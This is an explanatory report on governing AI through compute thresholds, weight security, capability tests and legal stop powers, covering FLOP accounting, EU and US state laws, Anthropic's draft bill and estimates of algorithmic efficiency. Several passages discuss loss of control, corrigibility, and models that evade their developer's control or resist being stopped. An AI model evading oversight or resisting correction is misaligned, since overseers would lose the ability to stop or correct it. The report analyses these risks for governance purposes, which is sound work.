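# Whether governing measurable parameters and standards can keep AI under human control

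## What would it mean to control AI through numbers and standards?

Many plans for keeping advanced artificial intelligence under human control rely on things that people can count or write down. A law may cap the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, or restrict who can buy the chips. Other rules govern the file that holds a finished model, impose duties based on its test score, or refer to a technical standard, which is an agreed document on how to build, test or manage a product. Most of these rules use a proxy, a quantity that stands in for danger because nobody can measure danger directly.

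The rules target general-purpose AI, software that writes prose and computer code, analyzes images and increasingly acts on computers with little supervision. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that the systems of late 2025 were not capable of this. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI was outpacing both science and policy and that there was no guarantee against catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

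### From chips to an agent

Developers train AI models on chips built for fast parallel arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit in large data centers and exchange data over fast links. An inspector with access to the building could count the chips and look up each one's operations per second, memory, and connection speed to nearby chips.

In the training run that follows, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a learning procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, the weights, to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this phase, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples or with rewards for good output. The quantity to measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into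 the model, counted in FLOP. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a rate, the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, performs 10^26 FLOP. The developer can calculate this total from its own logs, and a company that rents out the chips can estimate it, but outsiders can see only the building and its power lines.

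A training run produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. A developer can count the weights and the copies it has authorized, but nobody can count the copies once the file has been stolen or the developer has let anyone download it, as with open-weight models. A model's abilities can also spread without the file through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

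Running a model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training. But most AI computation goes to inference because so many people use the models at once. Providers can count the chips in service and the tokens (small units of text) they bill for. They can also use more computation on each answer. Newer models work through a problem in written steps before responding, which improves results in mathematics and coding without adding to the computation counted for training.

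An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, that let it pursue a goal over many steps. Operators can count running agents, list their permissions and log their actions. Testers can also score agents' performance. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Safeguards or limits can apply above a level of tested ability, called a capability threshold, or above an amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

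Measurements become less reliable as they get closer to harm. Chips are easy to count but several steps away from any harmful act. A test of an agent's hacking skill is closer to the danger, but its result depends on which tasks the testers chose and how hard they tried. Outsiders may also see less of the later stages than they expect. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the public and policymakers know little about systems that companies run only internally.

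### Three things called human control

"Control" in these debates covers at least three powers: deciding whether anyone builds a given system, deciding who holds it and what they use it for, and correcting or stopping it while it acts. A government can have one of these powers without the others.

Recent events and laws provide an example of each. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a US executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing for the development of new models, which leaves companies to decide whether to build them. A week after the order, the US government restricted use by barring foreign nationals from two of the most capable models of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. The European Union's AI Act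 addresses the running system by requiring that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a stop button or a similar procedure.

The technical ability to stop an AI system is only part of controlling it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish between technical and institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to do so. They argue that companies currently build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine systems and issue warnings but can't stop them, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

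*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats being in control more broadly, as the ability to set and reach one's own goals, without reference to power over anything else. On that view, a society might already have lost control if it could switch off every AI system but had come to depend on them too heavily to do so. The three narrower powers are easier to write into law, and they are what limits on chips or tests can plausibly secure.

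Rules on chips, training compute and weights affect who can build or possess an AI system. A developer cannot train a frontier model without enough chips, and will not train one if it obeys a ban on training above a set number of FLOP. Export controls and security for the weights affect who can run the trained model. These rules do not show whether the system accepts correction once it is running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses this property as corrigibility, which means that the system follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ completely in corrigibility. Evidence of it has to come from tests of behavior, and a standard or law has to require developers to run those tests and maintain a working means of stopping the system.

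Cutting the electricity may be an exception, since it would stop a running system through its hardware. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials might not know which building houses the agent, and on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that disconnected them from the grid. Even a successful cut would only stop the system, not correct it.

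Tests and standards do govern running AI systems, but so far only weakly. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. Perez also had two language models code reports of AI harm, and they coded roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained as having no stop. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system and did not, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, which a legal duty alone cannot supply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives one reason. For a kill switch to fire on certain events, people must specify those events in advance, and agents act too fast and in numbers too large for human supervisors to follow.

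Putting a person in the approval chain does not guarantee human control either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one of several layers of safety.

Lawmakers have begun to combine the different kinds of measure. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by California's governor recommended that developers disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, submit to independent audits and demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the panel's proposals, the state could also order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. California does not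 currently have that power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

### Why regulators turned to compute

Hardware attracted regulators' attention early. Sastry and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and several universities, gave the fullest explanation, which rests on four properties of hardware.

Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in conspicuous buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity that one party is using is unavailable to anyone else. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and compare their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch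 company ASML produced, and NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs.

The other ingredients of AI compare poorly. Sastry and colleagues rated them as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
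| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the group's judgments, not measurements. They rest on the fact that data and algorithms are information. Once someone has downloaded a paper that describes a training method, they can easily pass it on, even if the original host deletes it. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

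The relevant hardware is also a small share of all chips, so a rule could cover it and leave phones and game consoles alone. In 2022, high-end AI chips for data centers made up under 1% of all high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to a summary of the work by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Two countries also hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026).

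Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium. Both are scarce inputs to a long and expensive process that outsiders could in principle monitor. The comparison fails for the product, because a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can be duplicated by copying a file.

The four properties establish that governments could control hardware, but not that this would control the danger, and the group is fairly open about the gap. They call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and add that finding a data center does not reveal which models it hosts. Even the claim about quantity needs care, because counting the chips in a building is different from counting the operations that went into one model, and methods for the latter were not yet fully standardized when they wrote. They say compute policy can influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom," which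 covers building and possessing systems but not correcting them.

### Five conditions and a speed limit

For a measurable limit to keep a danger under control, five things have to be true:

1. The measure tracks the danger.
2. People other than the regulated party can measure it.
3. Crossing the limit triggers an action that reduces the danger.
4. Someone enforces that action.
5. The authorities revise the rule in time, as the technology changes.

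A road speed limit meets all five reasonably well. Harm rises with speed, since doubling a car's speed quadruples the energy it carries into a collision. The police can measure speed from the roadside without asking the driver. A fine makes most drivers slow down, and courts can collect it or take away the driver's license. Cars change slowly, so a limit that suits one generation of vehicles usually suits the next.

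It is unclear how much of this applies to AI, and the answer may differ for chips, weights, tests and standards. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but more capable models are not necessarily more dangerous, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialized models could be dangerous even with little compute. Measurement would require verification, meaning a check by an outside party that a declared fact is true or a promised limit has been kept, and much of the evidence is in the developer's own records. Requiring developers to notify the government of a training run does not change the model unless somebody acts on the notice. Enforcement is also difficult because, once copies of a file have crossed the border, a court cannot impound it as it would a car.

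The last condition may be the hardest to carry over to AI. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models over time. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better ones, could speed this up. When the process needs no humans, it is called recursive self-improvement. A legislature can leave a speed limit unchanged for decades, but nobody yet knows how often it would have to revise a limit on AI, or whether it could do so in time.

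## How is training compute counted, and what do laws attach to it?

Lawmakers have used training compute more often than any other quantity to decide which AI models a rule covers. A developer can count this compute from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it.

The first method needs the number of weights in the model, also called parameters, and the number of tokens in the training data:

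training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The learning procedure then works backward through the network to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but developers can use it before training starts because they choose both inputs in advance.

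The second method starts from the data center:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is usually well under half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

### One model, counted both ways

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training compute that Meta reported.

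Meta used up to 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and reported utilization of 38% to 43%. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilization, the cluster would sustain about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s and need about 70 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, after about 18 days.

That calculation uses the total from the first method, so it shows only that the figures are plausible. Meta's model card provides a more independent check. It lists 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips. At 40% utilization, that is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the design formula gives. Interruptions may explain part of the difference, because chips waiting for a restart add GPU-hours without adding training operations. Meta logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch.

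Both methods can be far off if the input is wrong. NVIDIA's specification sheet for the H100 also lists a peak twice as high, for a mode that skips certain zeros in the calculation, and using that peak doubles the estimate. The parameter count can cause an even larger error because many recent models activate only part of the network for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, well over it. The lower figure is correct because inactive parameters aren't used in the calculation, but an outsider who knows only the size of the file could not work it out.

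### What belongs in the total

The formulas suit a single long training run over a fixed body of text. Developers now do much more, and some of the extra work is hard to classify.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the good ones. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six more. A developer that discards most attempts therefore uses a lot of compute on text that never directly changes a weight. A count that covered only the updates would miss the compute used to generate attempts. For a model of Llama's size generating 10 trillion tokens, that would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used in its original training.

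Synthetic data poses a similar problem because the compute one model uses to write training examples for another is inference by the first model, even though it improves the second. The recitals of the EU AI Act, the explanatory text before its articles, partly settle this by counting compute used for activities intended to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept either counting method, provided that the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. Llama's 16% discrepancy would fall within that margin.

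Regulators also have to decide how to count compute when a company modifies someone else's model. Counting only the new training would let a developer build on a very large model and report little compute, while counting everything would treat a small firm that adapts such a model for its customers as the developer of a very large one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a thousand H100s running for 97 days at 40% utilization, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

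California's law counts compute more broadly, adding the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification a developer makes to an earlier model, with no one-third floor. A company's legal position can therefore depend on the counting rule as much as on the threshold.

### What happens above the line

These are the main laws and orders that use such a threshold:

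| Rule | Compute threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers a year later |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies had to report training activity, protection of the weights and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
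| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. | Takes effect in January 2027 |

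Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. The US government also used a 10^26 FLOP threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which imposed export rules on "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

A developer may train a model of any size under these rules, but crossing a threshold brings duties to test, report and publish. A provider can contest the European presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

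The developer estimates how many operations training used and decides whether the law applies. Officials do not routinely recount them. European officials can demand documents, evaluate a model and ultimately order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. They can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the state does not require developers to publish their compute figures. Whether outsiders could independently check those figures is a separate technical problem.

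In terms of the five conditions for a working limit, these laws give compute a limited role, which is to sort models into those that deserve attention and those that don't. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommended roughly this in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. It considers compute an excellent first filter and capability tests a promising complement, and it advises lawmakers to add exemptions and tiers of duties.

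### How many models the lines catch

A compute threshold is useful only if the regulator can handle the number of models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
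| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Their method starts with a projection of all the compute the world will use for AI. One published analysis estimated that this total grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while their own data for 2017 to 2023 showed training compute growing by a factor of 6.3 a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, which yields about 4.1. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the total to training released models, and for 2027 and 2028 they assigned 30%, with the rest going to inference and experiments.

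The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used 90% of all training compute, and those in the next band down used 8.6%. This distribution has been steady historically, and Kumar and Manning assumed that it would hold. They drew the largest model's share from a range of 5% to 50% because that share has varied a lot. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the compute used for released models in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 for only 15%. The simulation then fills each band with models until the compute runs out.

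The forecast probably undercounts models because its data come from the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones. But the number of models the law covers could be lower than the forecast, because European duties do not apply to a model offered only in China, for example. It could also be higher if many companies modify large models heavily enough to become providers themselves. Kumar and Manning point out that regulators who underestimate the number may lack the staff to enforce their own rules.

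The April 2025 counts are now old, and the leading companies mostly do not publish the parameter and token figures needed for a reliable update. To get from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP to the median forecast, developers would have to release an average of three more a month until the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning expect the pace to rise each year.

They also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload a small office could plan for. But a developer's duties would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival may keep secret. The threshold would also release older models from scrutiny because somebody had built a bigger one, even if the older models were no safer than before.

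### Regulating the company as well as the model

Another way to limit what a law covers is to consider who trains the model. A law can spare universities and startups by using revenue or research budgets, which appear in company accounts that auditors already check. California and New York both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it praised the law's exemptions for smaller companies.

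Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal version. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test allows the proposal to cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Company size is a flawed proxy for danger, though, because the proposal would not cover a small company with a dangerous specialized model.

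In the autumn Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to members of Congress. The draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

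The draft goes further than the American rules in the table, because it would let the government block a model. Compute plays no part in that decision. It determines only which developers the bill covers, and the power to block depends on a prediction of harm:

- There must be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
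- Only the Commerce Department may act, and it must persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim thought these conditions made a dangerous model very hard to stop. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) noted that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would override several state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what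 counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

Others judged the bill less harshly. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July with strong rulemaking powers. He also said that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency shutdown power, a reason for the weakness that even people worried about safety might accept. Anthropic had cause to worry about this because it had withdrawn its two best models in June under government pressure.

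Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to critics in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that halting a model was a substantial power and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the power could never be used. He promised to revise the provisions on state law. He also pointed out that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, which thezvi, though otherwise hostile, called a big improvement.

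Cimino's defense of the harm figures is less convincing. He said they came straight from existing California law, and the numbers do match. But California uses them to define the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for, while the draft bill would make them a condition for stopping a model. The government would have to show a judge that such a catastrophe was imminent, and a threshold that works for a planning duty can be far too high for an emergency power.

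### The dispute over 10^25

By mid-October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had also attacked the compute threshold, in his case for reaching too far. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

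Sacks returned to the point on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published new proposals for federal law. These included mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities exceed its safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Sacks replied that the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed cutoff of 10^25. Smaller developers would bear costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported.

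In a post quoted by OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he also complained that a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 10^25 FLOP would presumably inherit "the full weight of the regime." He called the plan obvious regulatory capture, meaning that a company was using regulation to hold back its competitors.

Sacks is right that the cutoff is outdated. The largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only five times the cutoff. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 is roughly correct, that multiple has grown twentyfold in three years, to 100.

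His claim about startups is much weaker if the bill keeps the size test from Anthropic's framework. The bill would then not cover a firm with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget, whatever model it fine-tuned. Anthropic has described the bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language, which suggests that the bill keeps the test, and Baker Botts also relies on the framework to describe the bill's scope. Cimino did not address the compute threshold in his October statement. He responded to criticism, mostly from people who wanted a stronger bill, about state law, model blocking, harm thresholds and the summer's incidents.

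Sacks's word "eventually" matters because successful startups do grow past $500 million in revenue. A large software company could also meet the size test without being near the frontier. Whether such a company would count as the developer of a model it only fine-tuned depends on the wording. A version of the European one-third rule would resolve most of these problems without changing the threshold.

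Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would limit the law to the very largest models, and a developer could avoid it by stopping slightly short. A threshold of 10^26, which California and New York use, would cover models within about a factor of ten of today's frontier. Anthropic's framework gives a reason to lower the threshold instead. It warns that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. Sacks compares the compute threshold with the largest models, which keep growing. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, it should be compared with the smallest model that could do serious harm, and better training methods may be reducing that size.

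## Does training compute track what a model can do?

Among models built with the same methods, those trained with more compute are reliably more capable. A language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. The equations for these curves are called scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases much of its case for compute thresholds on this pattern. Models with lower loss tend to score better on tests of ability, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals.

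Scaling laws are precise enough to help draft a rule. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) used one to decide how much fine-tuning should count toward a threshold. Under their scaling law, taken from the Chinchilla experiments, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%. Loss varies by about 1% through chance, so 2% is roughly the smallest improvement a regulator could be sure of. They therefore proposed ignoring fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the original compute. The European guidelines set a looser cutoff of one-third.

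*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the test results of many models on one scale, relates compute to ability with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope, k, is how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds. Its value comes from 12 of Meta's Llama models. The term b covers everything else that affects ability, including the network's design, data quality and training method. A compute threshold works as a capability threshold only while b stays constant, and b has been rising quickly.

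### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress raises b, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 times per year.

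Language models have improved faster, but nobody knows how much faster. The most cited estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is a factor of 3 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers favor an international limit on training, put the recent rate at a factor of 16 to 60 a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates and adds its author's best guess of 10.

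| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025, including gains from post-training | 16× or 60×, depending on the average | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
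| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The factor of 3 leaves out post-training, where developers have recently made large gains. MIRI measured how quickly anyone can match an existing model with less compute. Matching a model is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. This catch-up rate is also the relevant one for a threshold, since it determines how soon a smaller developer can reach a known ability while staying below the threshold.

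Thin data accounts for much of the remaining spread. MIRI took a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability and, for each score, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Many of the lines rest on only a handful of models. The compute required fell by a factor of 2 per year at the slowest score level and 30,000 at the fastest. The median yearly reduction was a factor of 16, and the weighted average was 57, which MIRI rounds to 60. Removing the fastest level would cut the weighted average to about 25.

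A critic objected that the result in the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute for the ability they got. Recalculating without them gave factors of 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, but expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about thirteenfold over the following year, while MIRI forecast a twentyfold fall. On this evidence, a factor of 3 looks too low for catch-up progress, and the estimate of 60 depends heavily on one score level.

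Statistical models also have weaknesses. In the equation above, a small error in k has a large effect on the estimated rate of progress. If ability at a fixed amount of compute rises by the same amount each year, halving the estimate of k squares the estimated rate, so a factor of 6 becomes 36. Some models also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate.

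Estimates of how much methods have improved also depend on the level of ability chosen as the target. Early developers could reach an easy target just by adding compute, which makes later improvements in method look small. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that moving from an easy to a hard target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate about tenfold.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. If most progress works this way, efficiency gains go mainly to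 developers who already have a lot of compute, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability would fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Better training data probably also explains much of the recent progress, and it may help small models just as much. Alibaba's Qwen models are encouraging for small developers but worrying for regulators, because Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute.

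### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that an ability first appears in a model trained with C0 FLOP, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs C0 / g^t. Setting this equal to a lower amount, C1, and solving for t gives the time until C1 is enough:

years = ln(C0 / C1) / ln(g)

The table applies this to an ability that first needs 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York.

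| Yearly efficiency gain, g | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about six months on the 16,000 H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1. A hundred H100s could complete 10^23 FLOP in a month. In two to six years, then, the work could move from one of the world's largest clusters to one that a mid-sized company can afford.

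Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives more time. If a dangerous ability first appears at 10^27 FLOP, roughly what David Sacks says the leading models now use, the compute needed to reach it would fall to 10^25 in 4.2 years at a yearly reduction of a factor of 3, and in 1.1 years at a factor of 60.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers the end of this process, when one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible. A card that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives nine and a half years to reach that level at a factor of 3 a year, four and a half at 10 and two and a half at 60. The longest of these roughly matches the window discussed in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview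 from the days of GPT-4. The host and guest talked about perhaps a decade or two before a home computer would be enough.

These are rough guides because the formula assumes that the rate is constant and that methods work as well in small models as in large ones. Some abilities may require a minimum model size, whatever the method. The formula also leaves out everything that happens after training.

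### Spending the compute later

A developer can train a smaller model and use more compute on each problem, either by having the model reason in steps or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. On a mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as using five times the training compute.

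The benefit usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. This is probably because solutions in these fields are easier to check than essays or business plans. A program can run a thousand candidate solutions against a test and keep the one that works. The exception matters for security because finding flaws in software is closer to coding than to essay writing.

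A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. If it used 10^14 FLOP per token instead, it could perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but its training would fall below every general-purpose threshold now in law. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest treating such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. But users can choose how much inference to buy long after training ends, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

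Cost limits this substitution for a company with millions of users, because every answer becomes more expensive. It limits an attacker much less, because an attacker may need only a few successes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. At that price, an attacker could afford to run a model for far longer than most customers would.

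The exchange rates come from experiments in 2022 to 2024, mostly before developers trained models to reason at length, and they may have changed since. Inference also complicates the figures for algorithmic progress. The smaller Qwen model that beat its predecessor wrote so many more tokens that its answers cost more, so some of the apparent saving in training is a cost shifted to the user.

### Learning from a stronger model

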